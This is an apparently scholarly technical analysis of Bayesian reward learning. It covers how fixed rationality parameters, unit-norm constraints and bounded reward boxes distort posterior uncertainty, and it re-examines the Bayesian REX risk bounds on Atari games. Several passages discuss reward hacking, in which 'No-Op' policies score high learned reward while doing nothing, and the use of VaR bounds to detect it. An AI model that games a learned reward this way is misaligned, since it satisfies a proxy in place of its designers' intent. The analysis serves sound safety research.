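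This could explain the low bounds. If the demonstrator's behaviour is best described by β = 5 but the analyst assumes β = 50, the posterior can fit the data by shrinking the differences between rewards, and it then understates the loss. Brown and Niekum do not report this derivation, but it agrees with their finding that the bounds fell as β rose. Setting β too low is safer because it gives good evidence too little weight, so the posterior stays closer to the prior and the bound is usually looser than necessary.

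A low β is also more suitable here than the 20% figure suggests because Brown and Niekum removed duplicate state-action pairs. They did this because the likelihood was sensitive to pairs that occur much more often than others. Suppose one of the four actions is best in a cell, and the random actions are uniform over all four. The demonstrator then picks the best action 85% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. After 20 visits, the record contains an average of 1.9 different wrong actions. With duplicates removed, each wrong action counts as much as the right one, so only about a third of the remaining pairs are correct. If the three wrong actions are equally bad, the β that fits these pairs is about a sixth of the one that fits the full record.

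Understating the loss matters when a robot uses the bound to decide whether it needs more help. In *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019) have the robot ask for demonstrations where its VaR is highest and stop once the VaR is below a threshold everywhere. If the loss computed from the posterior were a tenth of the true loss, the robot would stop too early. They also suggest setting the threshold relative to the optimal return, which makes it independent of the reward's units but doesn't correct a wrong assumption about β.

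### Comparing β across papers

A value of β is hard to interpret without knowing the size of the reward and the kind of data. Brown and Niekum cite earlier work that used values between 25 and 500 for expert demonstrations. *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf, 2011) simulated demonstrators with values from 2 to 8, for rewards that are non-negative and sum to 1 over all states. The Bayesian REX paper by Brown and colleagues uses two very different values.

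| Experiment | Size of the reward | β |
|---|---|---|
| VaR bounds, flawless demonstrations | L1 norm 1 | 100 |
| VaR bounds, 20% random actions | L1 norm 1 | Accurate above 1 and up to 10 |
| Bayesian REX, grid worlds | True weights from the L1 ball | 50 |
| Bayesian REX, Atari games | L2 norm 1 | 1 |
| Multitask study, simulated demonstrators | Non-negative, sum 1 | 2 to 8 |

The low β used for Atari can still describe a reliable judge, because the exponent contains β times the difference in total reward over a whole trajectory, and a game can last thousands of steps. For the shooting game Beam Rider, Brown and colleagues report average predicted returns of 17.1 and 22.7 for their two weakest trained players. At β = 1, a reward that gives two trajectories these returns implies a 99.6% chance of ranking them correctly. For a good and a bad human demonstration, the predicted returns are 12.4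 and 10.7, which implies an 85% chance. The assumed reliability therefore depends on the features and the length of play as much as on β.

In the grid worlds, Brown and colleagues used β = 50 for both demonstrations and rankings. With demonstrations, β multiplies the difference in value between two actions in one state, and with rankings it multiplies the difference in total reward between two trajectories, so the same β implies a different level of reliability in each case. This probably mattered little in these tests, because the rankings followed the true reward without error.

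### Inferring the reliability from the data

An alternative to choosing β is to infer it, as *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* (Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis, 2011) does. Its priors let each reward parameter range from 0 to 1 and give β an exponential distribution with mean 1, or Gamma(1,1). The sampler proposes a reward and a β together. In random environments and mazes, policies based on the inferred rewards did better than the demonstrator. They also did better than policies from the paper's implementation of Ramachandran and Amir's approach, but the two methods used different priors too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of inferring β.

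In this first version, the size of the reward can vary within its limits, so halving all the rewards and doubling β doesn't change the likelihood. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf therefore treat the reward as a measure, a set of non-negative amounts that sum to 1, with a Dirichlet prior. They say this clearly separates the reward from β.

When the demonstrated process never ends, requiring the rewards to sum to 1 does not fully separate their size from β, because behaviour depends on the differences between rewards. For example, in a process with five states, rewards of (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) with β = 4 give the same action probabilities as rewards of (0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) with β = 8. The second set has half the differences and twice the β, and the constant 0.1 cancels. Setting the lowest reward to 0 and the highest to 1 would remove this particular ambiguity.

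Comparisons between outputs can avoid the problem. Shen and colleagues prove that the temperature and weights that sum to 1 are both identifiable if the score differences span every direction. Under this condition, adding the same amount to every weight changes some of the choice probabilities.

Inferring β also makes its prior important. In the earlier example with two weights, suppose the prior on β is uniform in log β between 1 and 10, and w has the same uniform prior as before. The data determine that βw1 is about 1, so the posterior for w1 is approximately uniform between 0.1 and 1. The standard deviation of |w2| is 0.26, compared with 0.007 when the analyst fixed β at 10. This reflects the uncertainty better, but the range of w1 still comes from the prior limits on β. With an upper limit of 100, w1 could be as low as 0.01.

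If the data contain no errors, the prior also determines how large β can become. The Gamma(1,1) prior gives β only a 0.7% chance of exceeding 5, so even a long record without errors may leave β small and the differences between rewards large. An analyst who believes the demonstrator is an expert should choose a different prior.

Estimating β along with the reward also takes more computation. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf's simplest method draws rewards and values of β from the prior and weights each draw by its likelihood. It converged slowly on a chain of five states, and they call it very inefficient for long demonstrations, because fewer draws from the prior get appreciable weight as the demonstration grows longer. A Metropolis sampler doesn't start afresh with every draw, but it has to move along any ridge that connects β and the reward.

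Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf find the Boltzmann form awkward to justify and offer another model, in which the analyst puts a prior on how far the demonstrator's policy falls short of optimal. This may be easier to think about, but the shortfall is measured in units of reward, so doubling the reward doubles the shortfall. An analyst who fixes the size of the reward and puts a prior on the shortfall is therefore again assuming how good the demonstrator is.

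### Reward models trained on preferences

The same question of scale arises when developers of language models train reward models on people's choices between pairs of responses. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the Bradley-Terry model from a broader one by setting the scale of the logistic noise to 1. If the size of the reward is free to vary, this only sets the unit of reward to the typical noise in a judgement.

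The Bradley-Terry model assumes that every judgement is equally noisy. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out that it can represent disagreement between people only by shrinking the difference in reward. If 60% of people prefer one response, the difference is ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41, whether the two responses are almost equally good or sharply divide opinion.

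A Gaussian reward model instead gives each response a mean r and a standard deviation s. The probability of preferring the first response is Φ((r1 − r2)/√(s1² + s2²)), where Φ here is the normal distribution function. This brings back the original ambiguity, since multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same number changes nothing. Fang and colleagues remove it with additional labels that record whether a response is better than each of two fixed quality thresholds, τ1 and τ2. If z1 and z2 are the normal quantiles of the probabilities of exceeding them, then

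s = (τ2 − τ1)/(z1 − z2)  and  r = τ1 + s·z1

For example, suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1, and a response exceeds them with probabilities of 84% and 50%, respectively. Then z1 is about 1 and z2 is 0, so s is about 1 and r is 1. The distance between the thresholds sets the unit of measurement, which the comparisons alone cannot do.

On one data set, the Bradley-Terry model reached 71.7% accuracy on RewardBench, the Gaussian model 73.2%, and the best version with thresholds 82.1%. Fixing the scale may explain only part of this gain, because the extra labels came from another reward model or from a language model acting as a judge, and so also added information about which responses were good.

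Shen and colleagues leave the temperature free and report uncertainty about w/τ, where τ here is the temperature. This ratio equals the product βw, so their intervals don't depend on how the product is split between β and w. In simulations that drew the true values from the method's own prior, their 90% intervals contained the true value 88.9% of the time after 10 comparisons and 89.2% after 25. Intervals from the prior alone had similar coverage and width. There were 16 to 29 weights to infer, and ten comparisons can inform at most ten directions, so good coverage here is mostly evidence that the prior was correct.

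## Unit-norm constraints and Bayesian REX

Fixing both β and the L1 norm, with the norm set to 1, gave confident answers about a feature that no comparison involved. Bayesian REX fixes the L2 norm instead, so the squares of the weights add up to 1. With two features, the possible weight vectors form a circle, and a uniform prior makes every direction equally probable.

Suppose β = 1 and a person compares n pairs of trajectories that differ only by one unit of the first feature. The person prefers the trajectory with more of that feature with probability 1/(1 + exp(−w1)). This formula doesn't contain w2, whose prior standard deviation is 0.71. Yet if all n answers favour more of the first feature, the posterior standard deviation of w2 falls to 0.19 after 100 answers and 0.06 after 1,000. All figures in this example are derived, not reported results.

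To check them, let w1 = cos θ and w2 = sin θ. Each answer multiplies the posterior density by 1/(1 + exp(−cos θ)). Near θ = 0, the logarithm of this factor falls by about 0.27θ²/2, where 0.27 is the probability of the opposite answer when w1 = 1. After n answers, θ is roughly normal with standard deviation 1/√(0.27n), and w2 is close to θ when θ is small.

If the two weights instead have independent normal priors, the answers change only the distribution of w1. After 100 unanimous answers, the most probable value of w1 is 3.4, which predicts 97% agreement. On the circle, w1 cannot exceed 1, and a value of 1 predicts only 73% agreement. The probability of 100 unanimous answers under this constraint is at most 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁴, so an analyst who simulated answers from the posterior would notice that the model doesn't fit.

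The same check detects no problem if 620 of 1,000 answers favour the first feature. The data put w1 near 0.49, which the unit circle allows, and the constraint then forces w2 to be near +0.87 or −0.87. The standard deviation of |w2| is only 0.04. If the answers split 500 to 500, the estimate of |w2| is 0.998, with a standard deviation of 0.003. The constraint therefore makes a person who answers at random about the first feature appear to care almost exclusively about the second.

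On a circle, w2 measures relative importance, so data about w1 should affect it to some extent. With independent normal priors, the ratio w2/w1 also narrows after 100 unanimous answers, to a standard deviation of about 0.3, because w1 has grown. But when 620 of 1,000 answers agree, the normal priors leave this ratio centred on zero with a standard deviation of about 2, whereas the circle restricts it to values near +1.8 or −1.8.

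### From two features to many

Under a uniform prior on the unit sphere in k dimensions, the squared weights sum to 1 and each has the same expected value, 1/k. Each weight therefore has a standard deviation of 1/√k, which is 0.125 with 64 features. The chance that a given weight exceeds 0.5 in absolute value is about 1 in 45,000, so this seemingly neutral prior practically rules out a reward in which a given feature dominates. Adding another 64 features would lower each standard deviation to 0.088 without any new data.

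Now split the weight vector into the part u that the data can determine, which lies in r dimensions, and the part v in the remaining k − r. The two are at right angles, so

‖u‖² + ‖v‖² = 1

They share a fixed budget. Given u, a uniform prior on the sphere leaves the direction of v uniform, and each of its k − r coordinates has standard deviation

√((1 − ‖u‖²)/(k − r))

The data cannot change the direction of v, but any information they provide about the length of u changes the length of v. In the circle example, k is 2 and r is 1, so v has only one coordinate, and the constraint determines its magnitude but not its sign.

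*Optimality-based reward learning with applications to toxicology* (Weisenthal, Eckard and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar constraint to infer rewards for mice that press a lever for food, some of which have been exposed to a toxicant. A mouse's reward is −θD, where D measures how far its behaviour is from optimal and θ has one value for exposed mice (θ_E) and another for controls (θ_C). The method assumes that all mice end up with equal rewards, so the data determine only the ratio of the two values, and the constraint θ_E + θ_C = 1 fixes their scale. If exposed mice have four times the D of the controls, θ_C is 0.8. If a second toxicant has no effect, θ_C is 0.5, even if the control mice behaved identically in both experiments. Weisenthal and colleagues interpret θ_E by comparing it with 0.5, which is sound because that comparison depends only on the ratio.

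### Spheres, balls and simplexes

Other constraints divide the budget differently. The table gives the distribution of w2 in the two-feature example under five priors, with β = 1 throughout. The simplex is the set of non-negative weights that sum to 1, and the solid disc contains every vector with an L2 norm of at most 1. Each of the first four priors is uniform over its set.

| Prior on the two weights | SD of w2 before the data | SD after 100 of 100 | SD after 1,000 of 1,000 | w2 after 620 of 1,000 |
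|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle (L2 norm of 1) | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.06 | Near ±0.87 |
| Solid disc | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.06 | Anywhere from −0.87 to 0.87 |
| L1 norm of 1 | 0.58 | 0.05 | 0.005 | Near ±0.51 |
| Simplex | 0.29 | 0.03 | 0.004 | Near 0.51 |
| Independent standard normals | 1 | 1 | 1 | Unchanged |

The L1 norm and the simplex narrow the posterior fastest. On the circle, a small w2 lowers w1 by only about w2²/2, but with an L1 norm of 1 it lowers w1 by |w2|. Unanimous answers therefore penalize even tiny values of w2, and the standard deviation of w2 falls in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n.

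The solid disc avoids the false precision after mixed answers, because a vector with w1 = 0.49 no longer has to lie on the edge. Researchers who choose which comparisons to show a person often use the higher-dimensional version, the solid ball. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2017), Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues select each question to remove as much volume as possible from the space of candidate rewards. A follow-up, *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018), restricts that space to ‖w‖ ≤ 1, on the grounds that w and cw lead to the same preferences for any positive c.

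This reason doesn't quite fit the constraint. The solid ball contains both w and w/2, so it limits the scale of w but doesn't fix it, and under a noisy likelihood the two predict different error rates. Papers have continued to use the convention anyway. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019) calls a uniform prior on the ball "a very natural choice", *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) repeats the argument about cw, and *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (2025) adopts the prior from earlier work.

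With many features, restricting the weights to the solid unit ball is hardly milder than restricting them to the sphere, because nearly all of the ball's volume lies close to its surface. With k features, the share of the volume within radius r is r^k, so the radius that contains half the volume rises from 0.71 with two features to 0.989 with 64.

Recent work still uses the sphere. In *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, Mirenzi and Admoni (2027) study people who teach a robot by choosing pairs of examples. Their analysis starts from a uniform prior on the sphere and assumes noiseless answers, each of which rules out every weight vector on the wrong side of a plane. Under this assumption, the first answer in the circle example would eliminate the half with w1 < 0 and the other 999 would add nothing, so the standard deviation of w2 would stay at 0.71. The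 narrowing requires both a unit norm and a noisy likelihood with a fixed β, which makes the length of u informative.

Mirenzi and Admoni also point out that averaging weight vectors on a sphere can hide uncertainty. After a single correct answer, the average of the remaining vectors can point exactly at the true one even though most of them are still far from it. They therefore compute each vector's alignment with the true one and average those values, instead of averaging the vectors and rescaling the result to length 1. In ten dimensions, after such an answer, the rescaled average would have a perfect alignment of 1, while the average alignment would be 0.26.

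The simplex suits problems in which every feature can only help or only hurt. *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration* (2021) uses it with a Dirichlet prior when the analyst knows some of the preferences between terrains. If the analyst knows none, it uses a uniform prior over a discrete set of weights and excludes vectors whose weights are all equal, because they would make any demonstration look optimal.

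Shen and colleagues, who also use the simplex, summarize the remaining uncertainty by dividing the weights' average posterior standard deviation by their average prior standard deviation. A ratio below 1 means the weights have become less uncertain under the model, but it doesn't show that the comparisons involved every weight. In the table, the ratio falls to about 0.01 under the simplex constraint after 1,000 unanimous answers, though no comparison involved the second feature.

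Rescaling a reward is harmless when it only sets the units. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) uses a linear program to find one reward that satisfies a set of noiseless preferences, with every weight between −1 and 1. It then rescales the solution to an L1 norm of 1. To simulate noisy preferences, the paper scales the true reward so that the average preference probability is 0.9, which sets the person's assumed reliability explicitly instead of letting it depend on the norm.

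Normal priors are the main alternative. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026) combines a standard normal prior on the weights with the Boltzmann likelihood. With 64 features, this prior also nearly fixes the norm, at about 8 ± 0.7. However, the coordinates remain independent, so a longer u doesn't shorten v.

*RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for measuring uncertainty in reward models, includes a linear model with a normal approximation to the posterior. The inverse of the approximation's covariance matrix is the curvature of the negative log-posterior at the posterior's peak. Rankings add no curvature in an unidentified direction, so if the prior is normal with equal variance in all directions, the variance in that direction stays equal to the prior variance.

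### How Bayesian REX builds its posterior

Brown and colleagues designed Bayesian REX to learn from video of Atari games, where solving a planning problem for every proposed reward would take too long. They estimate that standard Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning would need over ten hours for each sample. Bayesian REX draws 100,000 samples in about five minutes on a laptop.

First, a neural network learns to turn four consecutive frames into 64 features. It trains on several tasks at once, using the features to reconstruct the frames, identify the action between two frames, predict the next features, estimate how far apart two frames are in time, and determine which of two clips comes from the better demonstration. Brown and colleagues then freeze the network and infer only the 64 weights of a linear reward.

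The data are 12 demonstrations by partially trained game-playing agents. The program receives the demonstrations ranked by game score, but not the scores themselves or the number of lives. The 12 demonstrations form 66 pairs, each of which contributes a Bradley-Terry term with β = 1. Because the features are frozen, the program computes the demonstrations' feature totals Φ only once, and evaluating each new weight vector then takes little more than 12 dot products.

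The sampler rescales each proposed vector to an L2 norm of 1. The prior excludes vectors that give the lowest-ranked demonstration a negative return and is uniform over the rest. The formula in the appendix instead requires an exponential to be negative, which would exclude every reward, but the intended rule is clear from the text.

Brown and colleagues say they fix the norm to reduce the ambiguity of inverse reinforcement learning and to compare policies across the posterior on a common scale. The second reason is partly convincing, because without a common scale a few very long weight vectors could dominate an average return. But fixing any norm at 1 would prevent this, and the choice of norm affects more than the units. An earlier workshop version, *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (Brown and Niekum, 2019), used 65 features, a uniform prior and an L1 norm of 1. A typical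 vector with an L1 norm of 1 in 65 dimensions has an L2 norm of about 0.17, so switching to an L2 norm of 1 at the same β makes typical log-odds 5.7 times as large.

To evaluate a policy, Brown and colleagues average its feature totals over 100 runs and multiply the result by each sampled weight vector, which gives a distribution of predicted returns. They report the distribution's mean and its 0.05 VaR, which here is the value that 95% of the predicted returns exceed. A cautious user would prefer the policy with the higher VaR.

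Agents trained on the mean reward of the Bayesian REX posterior scored higher on average than the best demonstration in all five games tested. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to break bricks, they averaged 391 points, while the best demonstration scored 32. These results show that the posterior contains useful rewards, but they don't show that its spread is right.

### What twelve demonstrations can determine

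The 66 rankings cannot determine all 64 weights, because m trajectories have at most m − 1 independent feature differences. With m = 12, the likelihood can inform at most 11 of the 64 dimensions and gives no information about at least 53. The requirement on the worst demonstration involves a feature total rather than a difference, so it can restrict one more dimension. For the remaining dimensions, at least 52, the only information is the unit norm.

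Brown and colleagues do not report how the posterior divides the norm between the two parts. The formula from earlier gives the spread of each unidentified weight for any division, taking 11 determined dimensions and ignoring the requirement on the worst demonstration:

| Length of the identified part | Length of the unidentified part | SD of each unidentified weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.92 | 0.126 |
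| 0.9 | 0.44 | 0.060 |

Under the prior, each weight has a standard deviation of 0.125, and the identified part of the weight vector has a typical length of √(11/64) = 0.41. If that length is 0.4 in the posterior, the unidentified weights are as uncertain as they were under the prior. If it is 0.9, their standard deviations are halved, so the data appear to be informative about all 53 of them.

The shorter length is probably closer to the truth. The uniform prior on the sphere makes an identified part of length 0.4 about 10¹³ times as probable as one of length 0.9, because far more weight vectors have the shorter length. The rankings would have to favour the longer length by the same factor to make the two equally likely. But feature totals add up over hundreds or thousands of steps, so even a short identified part can produce large differences in return. Once a weight vector predicts most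 of the rankings confidently, lengthening its identified part raises the likelihood very little.

If so, the artificial certainty of the circle example is mild in the Atari experiments. But the spread of 0.125 still comes from the number of features and the chosen norm.

The posterior doesn't account for the fact that the features were trained on the same demonstrations. It treats the 64 features as given, so any aspect of the game that the network failed to encode has a weight of exactly zero. In the workshop version, Brown and Niekum suspected that the posterior ranked policies poorly in some games because the features had overfitted to the rankings. The 2020 version added the tasks that do not depend on rankings, partly to prevent such overfitting. Brown and colleagues leave detecting missing features to future work.

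### The risk tables

Brown and colleagues tested the VaR on four agents, A to D, saved at successive stages of training on the true game score. They also tested a No-Op policy, which never does anything. In Beam Rider, this policy survives without scoring a point until the emulator stops after 99,994 steps. The last column is calculated from the published figures.

| Beam Rider policy | Mean predicted return | 0.05 VaR | True score | Steps | Mean minus VaR, per 1,000 steps |
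|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 17.1 | 7.9 | 480.6 | 1,373 | 6.7 |
| B | 22.7 | 11.9 | 703.4 | 1,413 | 7.6 |
| C | 45.5 | 24.9 | 1,828.5 | 2,390 | 8.6 |
| D | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,586.7 | 2,965 | 8.8 |
| No-Op | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 0 | 99,994 | 16.6 |

The No-Op policy ranks first by mean and last by VaR. Brown and colleagues conclude that VaR may help detect reward hacking, in which a policy earns a high learned reward without doing what the designer wanted.

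Much of that large negative number is due to the length of the run. A policy's predicted return is its number of steps times w·φ̄, where φ̄ is its average feature vector. The No-Op policy's mean exceeds its VaR by 1,660, which is 64 times the gap for policy D. But the No-Op run is 34 times as long as policy D's, so the gap per step is 1.9 times as large.

Suppose the No-Op policy stopped after 1,373 steps, like policy A, and its average features stayed the same. Its mean would be 1.4 and its VaR −21, both below A's. So the length of the run explains the high mean and most of the VaR's size, but not why the VaR is negative. Doing nothing earns a positive return under some of the sampled rewards and a negative return under others.

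The unit norm also affects the size of the gap between the mean and the VaR. If the whole gap came from unidentified directions, lengthening the identified part from 0.4 to 0.9 would roughly halve it. With the mean unchanged, the VaR would rise from −1,557 to about −690, although the data would contain no new information about those directions. The No-Op policy would still rank last, but whether a policy meets an absolute safety threshold could depend on how the posterior divides the norm between identified and unidentified directions.

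Brown and colleagues also ran Monte Carlo dropout, which estimates uncertainty by randomly switching off some of a network's weights and doesn't require a unit norm. In Beam Rider, it gave the No-Op policy a mean of 171.2 and a VaR of −3,385.7, and policy D a mean of 63.5 and a VaR of 11.0. Per step, the gap between mean and VaR is again twice as large for the No-Op policy. The two methods differ in more than the norm constraint, but this result shows that a long run can produce the same pattern without one.

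Two further tests kept the length constant. In Beam Rider, Brown and colleagues took the first 2,000 steps of three policies. One policy, which had learned to survive by moving back and forth between the enemies' lines of fire, scored 2.2 points. Its VaR was 10.2, below the 19.5 of an agent trained on the true score, so the bound still detected this policy. But an agent trained with Bayesian REX had the highest VaR, 38.1, although it scored 649 points against 2,135 for the agent trained on the true score.

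In Space Invaders, a human player who hid behind a barrier and scored nothing got a VaR of 39.0, because the game lasted 938 steps. A player who shot only two columns of aliens scored 315 points in 728 steps and got a VaR of 25.9. When Brown and colleagues compared only the first 600 steps, the three best-scoring styles of play had the highest VaRs. The VaR for hiding fell to 13.8, compared with 15.0 for shooting two columns.

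The results were less encouraging in Breakout, where the No-Op policy never releases the ball. The table also includes an agent trained on the MAP reward, which is the reward with the highest posterior density. After the first round of inference, Brown and colleagues ranked one run of this agent above the 12 demonstrations and one run of the No-Op policy below them, then repeated the inference with both runs added.

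| Breakout policy | True score | Steps | Mean, first round | VaR, first round | Mean, second round | VaR, second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.9 | 203 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| B | 15.8 | 608 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 8.7 | 5.5 |
| C | 27.7 | 849 | 10.6 | 5.8 | 18.3 | 12.1 |
| D | 41.2 | 1,021 | 13.9 | 6.2 | 26.3 | 17.1 |
| MAP | 401.0 | 8,780 | 98.2 | −370.2 | 606.8 | 289.1 |
| No-Op | 0 | 7,000 | 41.2 | 1.0 | −5.0 | −13.5 |

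In the first round, the VaR ranked the best player last and put the No-Op policy above A, even though A scored a little. Brown and colleagues describe both the MAP and No-Op policies as high-risk, but No-Op's VaR of 1.0 was higher than A's 0.5, so comparing the two would not have revealed No-Op's risk. They suggest that the MAP agent looked risky because no demonstration had reached the upper rows of bricks. The step counts support this explanation, because the MAP agent's gap between mean and VaR was 61 times D's while its games were only 8.6 times as long, making its gap per step seven times as large.

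The workshop version reached the opposite conclusions. The No-Op policy had a mean of 6,256.2 and a VaR of −134.9 over 99,994 steps, while the MAP agent's VaR was 75.7. Brown and Niekum had used a different norm, prior and set of features, and a No-Op run of a different length. The reversal shows that the result depends heavily on such choices, but it can't be attributed to the norm alone.

The two added rankings corrected the order of all six policies. They raised the number of dimensions the likelihood can inform from 11 to at most 13, and the new dimensions are the ones that matter for these policies. The re-run is therefore good evidence that asking about a suspicious policy helps, but weaker evidence about other policies that differ from the demonstrations, because Brown and colleagues tested the new posterior on the same two policies they had just ranked.

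In Seaquest, a submarine game, the No-Op policy scored nothing, but its predicted return had a mean of 2,471.6 and a VaR of 842.5, while no trained agent's VaR exceeded 25.4. The posterior placed high confidence in a wrong estimate, apparently because the sampled reward functions gave about the same reward for every step, whatever the player did. The mean predicted return per 1,000 steps was 24.7 for the No-Op policy and 24.6 for policy D. After Brown and colleagues added one ranked segment of 3,000 steps from the No-Op policy, its VaR fell to −578.2, the lowest of any policy.

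Brown and colleagues caution that their bounds are safe only if the features are good, the preferences are accurate and the Markov chain mixes rapidly. The bounds' safety also depends on the fixed norm and β = 1. In the workshop version, Brown and Niekum noted that the results are most useful for comparing policies, because the scale of the true reward is unknown. That advice is sensible for policies with runs of similar length, but the No-Op results show that a comparison can go wrong when one policy's runs last longer.

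## Bounded reward boxes and PolicyWalk

In a reward box, unlike on the unit sphere, each state's reward can lie anywhere between −Rmax and Rmax, whatever the other rewards are. A reward that affects no observed choice therefore keeps its uniform prior. In the earlier example with two features, if each weight had a uniform prior from −1 to 1, w2 would keep its standard deviation of 0.58 after any number of answers about w1. But moving along many unidentified directions changes several rewards at once, and a box can make the posterior very narrow along these directions.

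Ramachandran and Amir proposed the bounded reward box for analysts who have no opinion about the reward beyond its range. PolicyWalk, the sampler they introduced with it, is still the standard baseline in this field.

### How PolicyWalk works

With N states, a reward is a list of N numbers. PolicyWalk moves over a grid of such lists with spacing δ. The neighbours of a grid point are the 2N points reached by raising or lowering one state's reward by δ.

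1. Start at a random grid point R and find its optimal policy π by policy iteration, which alternates between computing a policy's values and switching to better actions.
2. Pick one of the neighbours of R at random, all equally likely. Call it R′.
3. Compute the Q-values of the old policy π under R′, for every state and action.
4. If some action now beats the one that π chooses, run policy iteration again, starting from π. Otherwise π is still optimal.
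5. Move to R′ with probability min(1, P(R′)/P(R)), where P is the posterior density. Otherwise stay, and record R again. Return to step 2.

Steps 3 and 4 save most of the computation. For a fixed policy, the values are a linear function of the rewards, so checking the old policy takes little time. When the policy changes, the new one usually differs only slightly, so policy iteration needs few rounds.

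A two-state process illustrates the algorithm. From either state, the agent chooses which state to enter next. The difference between the rewards is d = R(s1) − R(s2), and m is their average, or level. Both states offer the same choices, so V(s1) − V(s2) = d, and the log-odds of entering s1 are βγd from either state. Behaviour therefore depends on the rewards only through d, which leaves m unidentified. The example uses γ = 0.9 and, unless stated otherwise, β = 1. All its numbers are derived here, not taken from published results.

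Suppose the demonstrator entered s1 in 8 of 10 choices, the chain is at R = (0.5, 0.3), and δ is 0.1. The current policy always enters s1, and the two values are 5 and 4.8. PolicyWalk proposes (0.5, 0.4), which raises the second value to 4.9. Entering s1 is still better, so the policy does not change. The difference between the two values falls from 0.2 to 0.1, which makes the data 0.79 times as probable, so the chain moves with probability 0.79. A proposal outside the box has zero prior density, so the chain always rejects it.

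### What each prior implies about the level

Ramachandran and Amir list several priors, all of which treat the states' rewards as independent. Besides the uniform box, they suggest a flat prior over all real rewards for analysts who don't want to choose Rmax, and a Gaussian or Laplacian prior for problems where most rewards are near zero. For planning problems, in which a few goal states have high rewards and the rest low or negative ones, they suggest a Beta prior with density proportional to

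1/√((r/Rmax)(1 − r/Rmax))

This formula doesn't match that description very well. It allows only rewards between 0 and Rmax, and it is symmetric, so it makes high rewards as likely as low ones. About 20% of states would have rewards in the top tenth of the range, and about 20% in the bottom tenth.

In the two-state process, how uncertain the level appears once the data have determined d depends on which of the other priors is used. In the table, Rmax is 1, and the Gaussian and Laplacian priors have the same standard deviation per reward as the box, 0.58.

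| Prior on each reward | SD of the level if d = 0 | SD of the level if d = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform from −1 to 1 | 0.58 | 0.06 |
| Gaussian | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Laplacian | 0.29 | 0.67 |
| Flat, without limits | Infinite | Infinite |

The box figures follow from its geometry. Both rewards must stay between −1 and 1, so m can move only 1 − |d|/2 in either direction, and a uniform distribution over that range has standard deviation

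(1 − |d|/2)/√3

Under the Laplacian prior, the level m becomes less certain as the difference d grows. The prior density depends on |R(s1)| + |R(s2)|, which for a given d is the same at every level that keeps zero between the two rewards. A larger d widens the range of such levels. Only the Gaussian prior makes m and d independent, so that learning d doesn't change the distribution of m.

At d = 1.8, the box restricts R(s1) to between 0.8 and 1, and R(s2) to between −1 and −0.8. Rewards of 3 and 1.2 predict exactly the same behaviour, so an analyst who concludes from the posterior that s2 is unpleasant in absolute terms could be wrong. If the agent later reaches s2 and can only stay there or stop for good with a reward of 0, stopping is the better choice with probability 1 under the posterior, but the wrong choice under rewards of 3 and 1.2. Doubling Rmax to 2 raises the standard deviation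 of the level at d = 1.8 from 0.06 to 0.64, so the confidence came from the limit on rewards.

The effect grows with the number of states. Among 100 rewards drawn uniformly from −1 to 1, the gap between the largest and the smallest averages 1.96. If the data determined every difference between these rewards, their common level could move over a range of only about 0.04, which gives it a standard deviation of about 0.01. Before the data, the average of the 100 rewards has a standard deviation of 0.058. The standard deviation of the level would therefore shrink about fivefold, even though no observation depends on the level.

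The box also affects the prior on the difference itself. Because of the volume effect described earlier, a difference of 0 has ten times the prior density of a difference of 1.8.

The grid adds a small distortion in the other direction. With δ = 0.1, only three grid points in the box have a difference of 1.8, at levels −0.1, 0 and 0.1. The standard deviation of these levels is 0.08 instead of 0.06.

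### Pile-up at the boundary

Error-free demonstrations push the rewards in a box towards its boundary. If the demonstrator in the two-state process enters s1 every time, the likelihood rises with d, which is largest at the corner of the box where R(s1) = 1 and R(s2) = −1. After n choices, the distances of the two rewards from their corner values are roughly independent, and each follows an exponential distribution with a mean proportional to 1/n.

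| β | Unanimous choices | Mean of d | SD of the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 0 | 0 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 100 | 1.86 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1.98 | 0.005 |
| 10 | 100 | 1.03 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1.20 | 0.25 |

At β = 1, even the largest possible difference predicts that the demonstrator enters s1 only 86% of the time. The likelihood keeps rising with d, so the posterior concentrates in the corner, where both rewards look precisely known. At β = 10, a difference of 1 already predicts almost perfect choices, so the posterior spreads over the large differences and the level stays uncertain. Pile-up depends on the product βRmax and occurs when it is too small for the demonstrator's real reliability.

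An experiment in Choi and Kim's *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* may show pile-up in practice. They divided a 24 × 24 grid world into 36 regions with one reward weight each, and drew the true weights from a Gaussian distribution with variance 0.1. Posterior means computed with the true Gaussian prior were an average distance of 0.86 from the true weight vector, compared with 3.27 for a uniform prior. A vector of 36 such weights has a typical length of √3.6 ≈ 1.9, so guessing zero for every weight would have given a smaller error than the uniform prior did.

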